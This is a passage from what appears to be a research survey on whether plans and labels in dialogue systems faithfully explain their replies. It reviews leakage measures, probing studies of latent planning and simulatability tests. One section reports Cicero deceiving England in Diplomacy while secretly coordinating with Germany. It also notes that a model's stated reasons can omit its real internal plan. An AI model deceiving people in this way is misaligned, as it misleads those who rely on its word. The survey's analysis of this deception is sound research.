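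*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes leakage as predictive information in the concept scores that goes beyond the concepts themselves. For example, a planner might pass the generator a score for *sadness* between 0 and 1. During training, the planner might come to give ill users 0.71 and bereaved users 0.74, and the generator might learn to answer the two groups differently. A person reading either score would learn only that the user was probably sad. Tu and colleagues' emotional-support model could leak information in this way, because its generator receives a weighted mixture of eight strategies.

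A designer can reduce the risk by rounding each score to 0 or 1. Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that these "hard" concepts still leak, though less than unrounded "soft" scores do. The loss in accuracy can be small. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports that switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on bird species and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a harder set of 100 kinds of object. Park's own model also uses hard concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together. It reached 72.4% on the birds, and Park reports finding no leakage in it.

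The labels in Zheng and colleagues' system are words, so they are hard in this sense, but the generator can get more from a label than the word. When a transformer processes the token *sadness*, it computes activations for that token from all the preceding text, then uses them again when writing the reply. These activations may hold details of the cold that the word leaves out. Hiding the user's message from the generator at that stage would therefore leave part of the bypass open. To close it, a developer would have to run the network afresh with only the labels as input.

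### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as the information that the scores ĉ carry about the answer y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the model's scores. If the scores contain no information beyond the concepts they are named for, the second classifier should do no better than the first.

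Suppose people have labelled every user in a group *sadness*, but half the users should get a reply about illness and half a reply about bereavement. The label alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about which reply a user should get. If a classifier can use the scores to pick the right reply 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the leakage is about 0.53 bits.

The team tested the measure on artificial data where they controlled how much information leaked. As they reduced the leak, the estimate fell in nearly every configuration, though how steadily it fell depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true quantity of information. The team attributes them to noise in small samples. A preliminary test on a trained concept bottleneck model also showed the expected pattern, but the team leaves real-world data to later work.

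The measure would also be less reliable for dialogue, because it treats the human labels as the truth and people often disagree about emotions and changes of subject. If the model's score for *sadness* were more accurate than the annotator's label, the score would help the second classifier, and the measure would count that help as leakage.

A shuffling test checks for leakage without estimating information. The tester shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, so that a photograph of a crow might get the labels of a parrot, and trains the bottleneck model on the result. The concept names then have no connection with the pictures, so if the model still identifies birds well, its scores must carry information that the names don't describe. This shows that the design can leak, but a model trained on the correct labels may leak much less, since accurate scores would already help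 it identify birds.

### Side channels and the case for keeping them

Many designers of concept models have deliberately added a bypass, because their lists of concepts miss things that the task requires. They call it a side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on it. They run the model normally to get an answer y, then replace the contents of the side channel with something unrelated to the input and get an answer ȳ. Their score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree:

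SIS = E[ 1(y = ȳ) ]

A score of 1 means that cutting the side channel never changes the answer. Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy scored low, even on the task of adding two handwritten digits, where the named concepts were the digits themselves and so the side channel had nothing to contribute. Evidently, a model may not get its answer from the labels even when they contain it.

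They then added a training penalty for any difference between the two modes. In one of their models, which predicted from photographs whether a person was young, most of the largest weights were on unnamed signals. With the penalty, the weight moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. On the digit task, models with a simple final step were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, because a weighted sum of the concepts can't express the rule. A dialogue generator doesn't have that problem, because it is a large network that can combine its labels in whatever way the task requires. It uses the bypass because the labels omit so much of the conversation.

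*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having when concepts are incomplete, as they usually are outside the laboratory. If nobody has labelled scales, a model restricted to the other concepts will struggle to recognise a reptile. Leakage is "benign" on this account if the unnamed part supplies what the named concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the component that a person changes when correcting that concept.

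The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed signals. It identified 73.3% of species, against 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and the two models recognised the concepts about equally well. Leaky models often stop responding to corrections of their concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the classifier to find the right species when every named concept had been set to its true value, and corrections then worked well. For each species, the classifier's five most heavily weighted signals included an average of 4.3 of the restricted model's five most important concepts, compared with 2.0 without the extra training.

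This is good evidence that a bypass need not ruin control, but weaker evidence that the labels explain the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga says that incomplete concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. But the predictions of a model without leakage, including the wrong ones, do follow from its concepts, even if those concepts can't explain the correct answer. In the leaky classifier, a reader who knows the 22 concepts still doesn't know what raised the accuracy by 26 percentage points.

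Open-ended chat is an extreme case of incomplete concepts, so Zheng and colleagues' generator needs its bypass. The condition about corrections suggests that if someone changes *sadness* to *happiness*, the reply should become cheerful even though the generator still has access to the mention of the cold.

### Replies built from stored phrases

In a few working dialogue systems, mostly for narrow tasks, the conversation affects the reply only through the labels. Hua, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Dialog-to-Actions*, describe a customer-service system for electric-bike rental at the Chinese company Meituan. They cut the replies of human staff into segments and grouped those with the same meaning into 1,420 "actions". One action, A226, covers phrases such as "I am really sorry". A small network predicts a sequence of actions from the conversation. For each action, the program draws a stored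 phrase at random, favouring those staff used most often, and then joins the phrases together.

The draw does not depend on the conversation, so the conversation can affect the wording only through the actions. Coverage is therefore as complete as it can be, and the system still performed nearly as well in this setting as T5, a pretrained language model. Its overlap with human replies was slightly lower (a BLEU-4 of 44.8 against 46.8). In live use, annotators gave the top satisfaction grade to 95 of its 120 dialogues and 94 of T5's, and the bottom grade to 10 of its dialogues and 7 of T5's. It was also hundreds of times faster than T5 on long replies.

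The system is limited, however, to phrases that staff have already typed about one company's bicycles. The labels also explain less than their coverage suggests. A choice among 1,420 actions carries up to 10.5 bits, compared with 2.8 for a choice among Xu and colleagues' seven acts, and A226 determines the wording because it is nearly the wording itself. The explanation that the system apologised because it chose the apology is faithful, but a developer would learn little from it.

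### Facts from a database, wording from a network

In another approach, information that bypasses the labels can affect the wording of a reply but not its facts. *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge. The system keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each kind of food, price range and area the user might want. The program turns the most probable values into a database query and picks one of the matching restaurants at random. The network writes the reply with placeholders for details such as the name and address, and the program fills them in from the database.

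If the system recommends an expensive restaurant to someone who asked for a cheap one, a developer can trace the mistake to the belief state or the database. This resembles delegating an answer to a tool. It works because a program can look up facts such as a restaurant's address, but it can't look up most of what a friend would say about a cold and a concert.

The network writes the reply's skeleton from a vector that combines the belief state, the number of matches and a string of unlabelled numbers that summarises the user's sentence. Through those numbers, anything in the sentence can influence the wording of the reply without passing through the labels.

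Wen and colleagues also identified an influence from the language model itself, which learns which words usually follow which. These learned patterns come from neither the labels nor the conversation, and they affect the choice of the next word alongside the vector. The study compared an ordinary design, which feeds the vector and the previous words into the same calculation, with a "hybrid" that keeps the two apart except for gates that regulate how much of each gets through. In the version of each design that completed the most tasks, the hybrid completed 81.8% and the ordinary design 79.4%, while overlap with the human replies was almost the same (0.227 against 0.228). Separation made the vector's contribution easier to inspect, and here it seems to have improved the system too. But it controls only how the vector enters the calculation, and the vector still contains the unlabelled numbers.

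### Answers drawn from a written rationale

Plans written in ordinary sentences can hold much more information than a list of labels, which makes a strict bottleneck more realistic. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tests such a bottleneck on two tasks. One is answering multiple-choice commonsense questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The other is judging whether one sentence follows from another. One model reads the question and writes a rationale, and a separate model receives the rationale and any answer options, but never the question.

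They compared the pipeline with a single model that writes its answer and then a rationale, and with a model that only answers.

| Accuracy | Answer only | Answer, then rationale | Rationale, then answer (pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Everyday questions, three options | 69.2% | 64.8% | 53.5% |
| Everyday questions, five options | 61.8% | 55.6% | 45.5% |

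The pipeline guarantees that the question affects the answer only through the written rationale. On everyday questions, it was 10 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the single model. Poor rationales caused some of the loss, but rationales written by people also had gaps. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave these to the second model, adding the question still raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% with three options and from 68.6% to 80.8% with five. People had written rationales such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" for readers who knew the question. On the sentence task, where the instructions had asked for self-contained rationales, adding the question raised accuracy by only about one point.

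The single model is more accurate, but it gives its answer before its rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues added noise to the model's input and found that answers and rationales degraded at similar noise levels. They treat this similarity as a minimum requirement for faithfulness. An answer and a rationale that each depended on the question, but not on each other, could also pass this test.

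These were small models by present standards, and a current language model would probably write fuller rationales and lose less. A chat system could use the same arrangement. For the concert message, the planner might write: "The user has a ticket for Saturday but has caught a cold. Say that this is bad luck and ask whether they still intend to go." A second model could produce the whole reply from those sentences alone, including the "still" that the labels *inform, question; luck, concert* could not account for. The plan would be longer than the reply, and the second model could not use anything the planner left out. If the user had mentioned ten turns earlier that a sister was coming too, and the planner omitted this, the second model could not ask about her.

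A developer who didn't want to accept that loss could keep the bypass and measure its effect. The generator would write several replies from the plan alone and several from both the plan and the conversation, and people would compare the questions, advice and acknowledgements in the two sets. If only the second set mentioned the sister, that detail must have come through the bypass, and the plan could not explain it.

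## Why the model chose that plan

The designers' fourth premise is that people can understand why the planner chose its labels. A developer can know that a reply followed from its plan and still not know where the plan came from. A plan such as *inform, question; luck, concert* contains no reasons, so they have to come from elsewhere, such as the planner's training, the program that runs it, its hidden states, or a separate record of goals that the designers built in.

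### When the plan repeats the reply

Suppose a user asks why the system brought up the concert, and the developer answers that *concert* was in the plan. The gold-plan tests suggest that this is true, since about 92% of the planned topic words appeared in the replies. But the answer explains little, because a topic word in the training data of Zheng and colleagues is by definition a word of the utterance. The plan therefore contains a piece of the reply, written a few tokens early. Saying that the system mentioned the concert because it planned to is not much better than the explanation given by a would-be doctor in a Molière comedy, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

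Citing the planned word explains a little more than repeating the reply would, because the word comes before the reply and a person can delete it. It also tells the developer that the topic was set before the sentence began, rather than chosen after "go to the". It doesn't explain why the planner picked the concert and not the cold. An emotion label such as *sadness* repeats less of the reply, since it can account for several features at once, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that emotion.

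A real reason would also show what could have changed the plan. "It planned a question because the user hadn't said whether they were still going" implies that the planner would have done something else if the user had said. Anyone could test this by adding the missing information to the message and running the planner again. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zheng's team reports such a test, but their papers reveal two causes of the plans that no label records.

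### A reward for long conversations

The planner in the 2018 system first learned to predict which act a person would use next. Nearly half of its training dialogues had five turns or fewer, and this training did not favour acts that keep a conversation going. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned it with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out choices and those that earn a higher numerical reward become more likely.

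Two copies of the system talked to each other for up to 20 turns, starting from a message in the training data. To score an act a in a conversation s, the program simulated ten continuations and calculated

r(a, s) = 0.67 · E[length] + 0.33 · E[relevance]

Length is the number of turns in a simulated conversation, which the program ended when one speaker nearly repeated itself or three consecutive utterances were almost the same. Relevance is a score from another network trained to distinguish real replies from randomly chosen ones. The team froze the generator, so the reward could change only the choice of acts. They did this partly to keep the replies from drifting away from human language.

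Length probably counted for far more than relevance in the reward, even though its weight was only twice as large. The formula uses the raw number of turns, while a relevance network of this type normally gives a score between 0 and 1. If this one does, each extra turn adds 0.67 to the reward, while going from complete irrelevance to perfect relevance adds only 0.33. With invented numbers, an act that keeps the subject and leads to six turns with a relevance of 0.8 would get a reward of about 4.3, while a change of subject that leads to eight turns with a relevance of 0.4 would get about 5.5.

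The planner changed accordingly.

| Simulated dialogues | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one switch of context | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Average turns, all dialogues | 7.36 | 7.87 |
| Average turns, dialogues with a switch | 8.66 | 8.18 |
| Average turns, dialogues without a switch | 4.78 | 2.67 |
| Share with at least one question | 36.5% | 32.4% |

Dialogues with and without a switch both became slightly shorter. The overall average length rose only because many more dialogues contained a switch. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the tuning promotes switching but makes the current reply somewhat less relevant.

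When the tuned system asks someone about their vacation plans under the label *switch the context, question*, it does so partly because changing the subject had been rewarded in conversations between two chatbots. The label doesn't show this. The researchers say the system changes topic to keep the conversation alive, which is a fair summary of that reward. But they explain the untuned version's replies in the same way, even though its planner was trained only to imitate people. Since both planners can choose the same label after such different training, the label isn't evidence of a purpose.

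The reward also explains only why the tuned planner tended to switch context, which it did in almost every simulated dialogue. It doesn't explain why the planner switched at a particular point, because the planner computed that from the conversation so far in a way people can't interpret. A developer could investigate the timing by deleting parts of the conversation and recording how the probability of each act changes, much as LERG does for the words of a reply. This should be easier than explaining a reply, because the planner is an ordinary classifier with only seven possible outputs.

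### A rule that lengthens the topic list

In the 2021 system, part of the plan comes from a rule in the surrounding program. Zheng and colleagues require the list of topic words to be at least five tokens long but set no minimum for emotions or acts. The network ends a list by producing a special marker, and the program keeps that marker's probability at zero until the topic list is long enough.

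If each Chinese character counts as one token, as it does in most of the team's metrics, two words of two characters each and the separator between them make exactly five tokens. The human utterances in the test data have only 1.16 topic words on average, so the plan may include a second word only because the program didn't let the network stop. In the concert example, the network might have chosen *luck* and then added *concert* because it had to continue. If so, the reply mentions the concert partly because one topic word was too few.

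The team introduced the rule to make replies more informative. Without it, the replies are less varied and topic recall falls from 13.1% to 2.7%, below the 5.0% for the version without planning variables. This is probably because the network often wrote an empty list when the program allowed it, and the generator had learned that an empty list precedes a reply without topic words. Most of the system's success with topic words therefore depends on this rule, which does not appear in any plan.

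A developer could find the forced words by recording the marker's probability before the program suppresses it. If the network gave the marker a probability of 0.9 after *luck*, the rule is the main reason *concert* follows.

### Whether the choice comes before the label

A network may also choose a kind of reply before it writes any label. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for signs of this in eight open language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained small networks, called probes, to make predictions from a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any of its response.

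The probes could predict from these states roughly how long the response would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would have, and which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story. They did clearly better than chance and still worked, though less accurately, on datasets they had not been trained on. In one task, the models had to explain their reasoning before choosing an option, and a probe could often predict the option before the explanation began. A dialogue model's hidden state might similarly favour a sympathetic reply before the model writes *sadness*.

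A successful probe shows only that the information is present. After the concert message, the hidden state contains information about the cold, which a probe with enough training examples could use to predict a sympathetic reply even if the model had not planned one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future numbers, but the model needs no plan to count. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Dong and colleagues leave that question to later research.

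Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the hidden state from which a probe can predict a story's animal also determines the model's choice of animal. They first repeated the earlier probing experiment and got similar accuracy for the one model that both studies used. They then replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the state determined the choice, the second animal should have appeared in the story. It appeared less than 10% of the time in every model, and more than 70% of the stories kept their original animal. The models may have stored the choice in several places, and this experiment changed only one, but it was the one the probe had used to predict the animal.

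A model's stated reason for a plan may leave out whatever led to that plan, because its hidden state can contain information about its coming reply that its own account omits. When Dong and colleagues had models estimate the length of an answer before writing it, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions, though the probes had the advantage of training on many examples of this exact task.

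### Changing the rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets are convenient for interventions because a particular sound must occur at a predictable place several words later. In an example from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the first line ends with "a sudden sense of fright", and the model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could prepare the rhyme at the line break, or it could write most of the second line and then find the rhyme by attending to "fright".

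Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the hidden state at the line break than from the states just after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a line that ended in a word with a different sound, such as "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

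| Model | States replaced at the last word of the first line | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The information was available at the line break in the three largest models, but only Gemma-3 27B used it. The others depended on the last word of the first line throughout. The percentages are rough because there were only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and 2% is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another.

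Under Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard for planning, an internal representation must both cause the planned word and shape the words that lead up to it. Qwen-3 14B met this standard on a short task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it had an active feature for *accountant*, which made it write "an" instead of "a". Suppressing such features made the correct "an" less likely.

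Couplets were harder. The researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words they wrote before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters rarely plan several words ahead, although larger ones plan more.

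Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call planning ahead for a rhyme universal. They steered the rhyme by adding the average difference between the activations for two rhyme sounds, usually at the last word of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in that word. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so steering had also changed the earlier words in the second line to suit the rhyme.

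The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they tested the preceding words, which could have hidden a small effect of those words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak hint from the preceding words could show up. The hint may also come just before the rhyme, as in "bathed in a golden", and Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range planning in their larger models too.

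None of these experiments used a model that writes dialogue labels. A rhyme is a single sound in a known place, whereas *sadness* can affect a whole reply. To test a dialogue plan, a developer would alter the hidden state h that precedes the label, for example to favour congratulation. If the label changed from *sadness* to *happiness*, the hidden state had influenced the plan. The developer would then restore the original label, keep the altered state, and measure what is left:

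direct effect = Pr(reply congratulates | altered h, *sadness*) − Pr(reply congratulates | original h, *sadness*)

A large effect would mean that the early choice reached the reply without going through the label. An effect close to zero would mean that the choice worked through the label, and the plan could then be a faithful explanation of the reply even though the choice came first. An early choice doesn't by itself make the plan unfaithful, since something in the network has to make a label likely before the network writes it.

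This test matters more for Zheng's single network than for Xu's separate planner, because Zheng's network can reuse its earlier activations while it writes the reply, whereas Xu's planner passes on only the act.

### Reasons taken from goals and beliefs

Some systems do record why they planned an utterance. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018), a position paper, argues for an older approach in which a system reasons about what people believe and want, and treats speaking as one kind of action. Such a system should be able to answer "why did you say that?", because its plan for an utterance includes the utterance's purpose.

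Cohen, in *A Planning-Based Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System*, describes a planning-based system called Eva. Eva infers what the user is trying to achieve and how, checks for obstacles, and looks for ways around them or for other ways to serve the user's larger goals. It then plans its own actions, which include requests, offers, recommendations and questions. Each of these speech acts has a formal definition that the planner uses in its reasoning. Speech acts change what people believe or intend, just as physical actions change the physical world. Cohen, Galescu and Shvo (2025), in *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems*, base such systems' explanations on a theory of mind, a representation of what other people believe and want.

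Given the concert message, a system like Eva might infer that the user wants to attend on Saturday and that the cold is an obstacle. It could help the user get there or help sell the ticket, depending on whether the user still intends to go. Only the user knows this, so the system plans a question. If the user asks why, it can answer, "I needed to know whether you still want to go, because otherwise I could help you sell the ticket." This reason contains much more information than *question; concert*. It also implies that the system would not have asked if the user had already decided to stay at home.

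To plan that question, the system has to represent that the user knows something it doesn't know itself. In logical notation, with B for "believes", S for the system and U for the user, this is roughly

B_S ∃x B_U (decision = x)

The system believes that there is some decision x that the user believes they have made, but doesn't know which one. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* points out that a simple database can't represent a user's beliefs in this way, because it could store "going" or "not going" but not the fact that the user knows the answer.

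Because Eva reasons with explicit rules about beliefs and intentions, a developer could delete a belief, rerun the planner and check whether Eva still asks the question. Eva's answer to "why?" can be faithful to its reasoning even when the belief behind it is wrong. If Eva offered to sell the ticket because it mistakenly inferred that the user wanted to stay at home, the user could learn this from the explanation and correct it, whereas a bare label such as *offer* would leave the user to guess the reason.

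Eva's reasons also go back only as far as the goals and rules its designers supplied. Someone must also define in advance what each kind of action achieves, which is practical when the user has a task to complete but much harder in open-ended chat. Eva can plan greetings and expressions of emotion, but few people could state precisely what a reply like "What bad luck" is meant to achieve.

### Messages based on intended moves

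*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that combines explicit planning with a neural language model. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero more than doubled the average score of the human players over 40 online games.

Cicero's planner uses the board and the conversations to predict what each player will do, then searches for moves that should turn out well. It gives the language model an intended move for Cicero and one for the message's recipient. The language model writes a message based on these moves, and other components filter out unsuitable drafts. If Cicero asks for help with an attack, a developer can therefore trace the request to the planned attack, and the attack to its estimated value compared with the alternatives. But the estimates come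 from neural networks, so there are no readable reasons for the estimates themselves.

In Diplomacy, unlike in chat, the moves also show whether players did what they said they would. Meta's researchers designed Cicero to write messages that match its intended moves, but the planner recalculates as new messages arrive. Cicero can therefore make a promise that matches its plan and break it after the plan changes. Someone who reads only the message and the final move can't distinguish this from a lie.

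In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue that changes of plan cannot explain every broken promise. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the same area, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because the agreement with Germany came first. The order of the messages supports their claim but doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The planner may have chosen moves that required England to be misled, or the language model may have written a reassurance that didn't match the moves it had received. Finding out would require comparing each message with the intended moves behind it.

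A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), suggests that Cicero won mainly through strategy, not deception. The researchers ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and translated the messages into a formal notation to separate talk about moves from other language. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but struggled with both deception and persuasion. Its messages therefore explain little about why it won, even when they matched its plans.

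## What developers and users can do with the labels

The designers' fifth premise is that people can use the labels. Zheng and colleagues had in mind a developer who would debug a bad reply by checking the labels that came before it. A user might instead use them to judge what the system will do next or whether to trust it. An explanation can help with such tasks even if it is false, so its usefulness has to be tested separately from its truth.

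### Tracing a bad reply to its source

Suppose the system answers the concert message with "Congratulations! Have a great time on Saturday!" The developer finds one of three records in the log.

| Label for the user's emotion | Planned emotion | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|
| *happiness* | *happiness* | The system misread the user |
| *sadness* | *happiness* | The planner chose a poor plan |
| *sadness* | *sadness* | The generator worded a good plan badly |

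A record of the labels narrows the developer's search for the cause of a bad reply, because otherwise they would have only the reply. The record shows where a wrong label first appeared, but that label may not have caused the reply. If the system wrongly labelled the user as happy and then congratulated them, the planner may have planned *happiness* because of the words "finally got tickets", whatever the earlier label was, since it also receives the message itself. This is quite likely, because removing the understanding variables hardly changed the replies. Improving the system's recognition of emotions could therefore leave the congratulations unchanged.

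A bypass can also lead a developer to blame the planner by mistake. When a cheerful plan comes before a cheerful reply, the plan will naturally seem to be the cause, but the generator may have picked up the cheerful tone directly from the message.

Some bad replies will also have wrong labels by coincidence. About two in five of the system's emotion labels for users' messages would not match human judgement, by the rough estimate in an earlier section. Even if the labels had no effect on the replies, about two in five bad replies would have a wrong one. A developer can check a sample of good replies for comparison. If wrong labels are just as common there, they probably aren't causing the bad replies.

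A more direct check is to correct the suspected label, changing the user's emotion to *sadness*, and run the planner again on the same message. One run is enough for this step because the program always takes the most probable labels. If the planner still chooses *happiness*, the developer needs to examine the planner as well.

The developer would then set the planned emotion to *sadness* and generate perhaps 20 replies, since the wording varies from run to run. If 17 of 20 replies congratulated the user before the correction and only 2 do so afterwards, the error was in the plan. If 16 still do, the congratulations could be coming from the user's message or from another label in the plan, such as the topic word *fun*. The developer would therefore correct the remaining labels one at a time before concluding that the generator is bypassing the plan.

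Some replies are bad even though all their labels are correct. For example, "What bad luck. Who are you going to the concert with?" fits the plan *inform, question; luck, concert* as well as the sensible reply does, but it ignores the cold.

People who work with language models look for faults in this way. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in written reasoning, eight of nine experienced users reported reviewing such reasoning sometimes or often. The survey gave them separate tasks for finding the wrong steps and finding the root causes. Checking labels helps with the first task, but the second usually requires a rerun. Zheng and colleagues report no case of a developer doing either.

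### Showing how each part of a dialogue act is worded

When the plan is good but the wording is bad, the labels offer little further help, because the generator is opaque. Li and Yao (2020) try to make this last step interpretable in *Interpretable NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Heterogeneous Rendering Machines*. In their system, a dialogue act also includes the facts to convey, such as *inform; name: The Golden Curry; food: Japanese; customer rating: 1 out of 5*.

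For each word or phrase, a switch chooses one of three components. One copies a fact exactly, another rewords a fact, and the third supplies ordinary words such as "is" and "a". The system's record of these choices links "The Golden Curry" to the name and "has low customer ratings" to *1 out of 5*. If a reply left out the price, a developer could see that no phrase was linked to it.

Fifteen people judged whether the system had linked each fact in 200 test cases to the right part of the sentence. The alignment score is the share of facts linked correctly. VQ-VAE and Gumbel-softmax are two ways of training a network to choose one option from a set. BLEU measures overlap with human wording.

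| System | Alignment score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One component at a time, VQ-VAE | 0.872 | 0.681 |
| One component at a time, Gumbel-softmax | 0.815 | 0.667 |
| Blend of all three components | 0.621 | 0.697 |
| TGen, an earlier system | 0.562 | 0.659 |
| NLG-LM, an earlier system | 0.495 | 0.684 |

Blending the components gave the closest match to human wording but made the links much less accurate. Li and Yao describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

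The score measures whether the links look right to people, so it is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. A copied phrase does come from its linked fact, because the component inserts that fact. For reworded phrases, the link depends on attention weights, the same doubtful evidence that Li and Yao used to interpret the two earlier systems. The links also sometimes fail. For example, the system described a riverside restaurant as "outside Cambridge City Centre" but did not connect the phrase with *riverside*. Li and Yao acknowledge that the field lacks a proper measure of interpretability and that theirs takes a lot of human labour.

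In open-ended chat, this kind of record would work for topic words. An emotion such as *sadness* is harder to record because it can affect the whole reply and may not correspond to any particular phrase.

### Testing whether labels help people predict replies

Li and Yao did not test **simulatability**, which is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two tests to compare students' predictions with and without explanations from five methods. In forward simulation, the students studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the output and an explanation, and predicted what the model would do if the input changed.

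Few of the explanation methods clearly helped the students. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on tables of personal data but by only 1 point on film reviews. A method that compares each case with typical examples raised accuracy by almost 10 points when the input changed. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

That last result matters for dialogue systems because their designers have mostly relied on ratings. The annotators of the 2018 and 2021 systems rated replies, not explanations. *ESCoT* (2024) describes an emotional-support system designed to be interpretable. Two professional annotators judged the consistency of 100 of its chains of reasoning, which include reasons for the chosen strategy, but they did not have to predict anything either.

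A fair test for dialogue labels could use counterfactual simulation. All participants would read the concert message and the system's reply, and a randomly chosen half would also see the labels. A researcher would then replace "but I've caught a cold" with "but my sister can't come". Without seeing the new labels, all participants would predict whether the new reply asks a question, expresses sympathy or mentions the concert, since nobody could guess its exact wording.

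The test needs a control group that sees only the conversation, because people can predict a lot from that alone. LERG's user study had no group that read the whole message. The test should also include many conversations in which the system replied badly, because developers most want to foresee those replies and because participants could otherwise do well just by thinking of a sensible reply. Hase and Bansal balanced correct and incorrect outputs so that students could not succeed just by working out the right answer.

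If participants see the plan for the same reply they are predicting, the plan may simply give it away. Anyone who sees the topic word *concert* can guess that the reply mentions the concert. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, deal with this by sorting the cases according to whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. They calculate the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation separately for cases that leak the output (G₁) and cases that do not (G₀), then take the average:

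LAS = ½ (G₁ + G₀)

Suppose that 80 of 100 plans leak the reply and raise accuracy from 50% to 95%, while the other 20 raise it from 50% to 55%. The overall gain is 37 points, but the adjusted score is 25. For dialogue labels, G₀ is more informative than either figure because it measures the gain when the labels don't give the reply away, which is only 5 points here. Finding the leaks would require a third group that sees only the labels. There may also be few cases without leaks. In Hase and colleagues' data, even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on everyday questions and 97% of the time on pairs of sentences.

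Researchers sometimes save money by having a language model make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding explanations changed such predictions only slightly. On several datasets, the language model predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs from just the text and the names of the categories. When the researchers hid those names, the highest-scoring "explanations" merely revealed them. A language model taking the concert test could likewise predict a sympathetic reply without using the labels.

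### Studies of people who see a model's plan or reasoning

No published study seems to have tested whether dialogue-act labels help people predict replies. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), which extends this kind of test from classification to generated text, notes that relatively few studies have examined written explanations for generated text. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read a language model's reasoning or stated intentions.

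In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance with about 700 predictions. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some explanations misled people. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. A language model given the same task matched the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, which is a reason not to rely on one in place of human participants.

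Explicit plans may make errors harder to locate. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors in written reasoning about arithmetic, facts and logic, presented in six formats. The researchers had planted one error in each faulty example.

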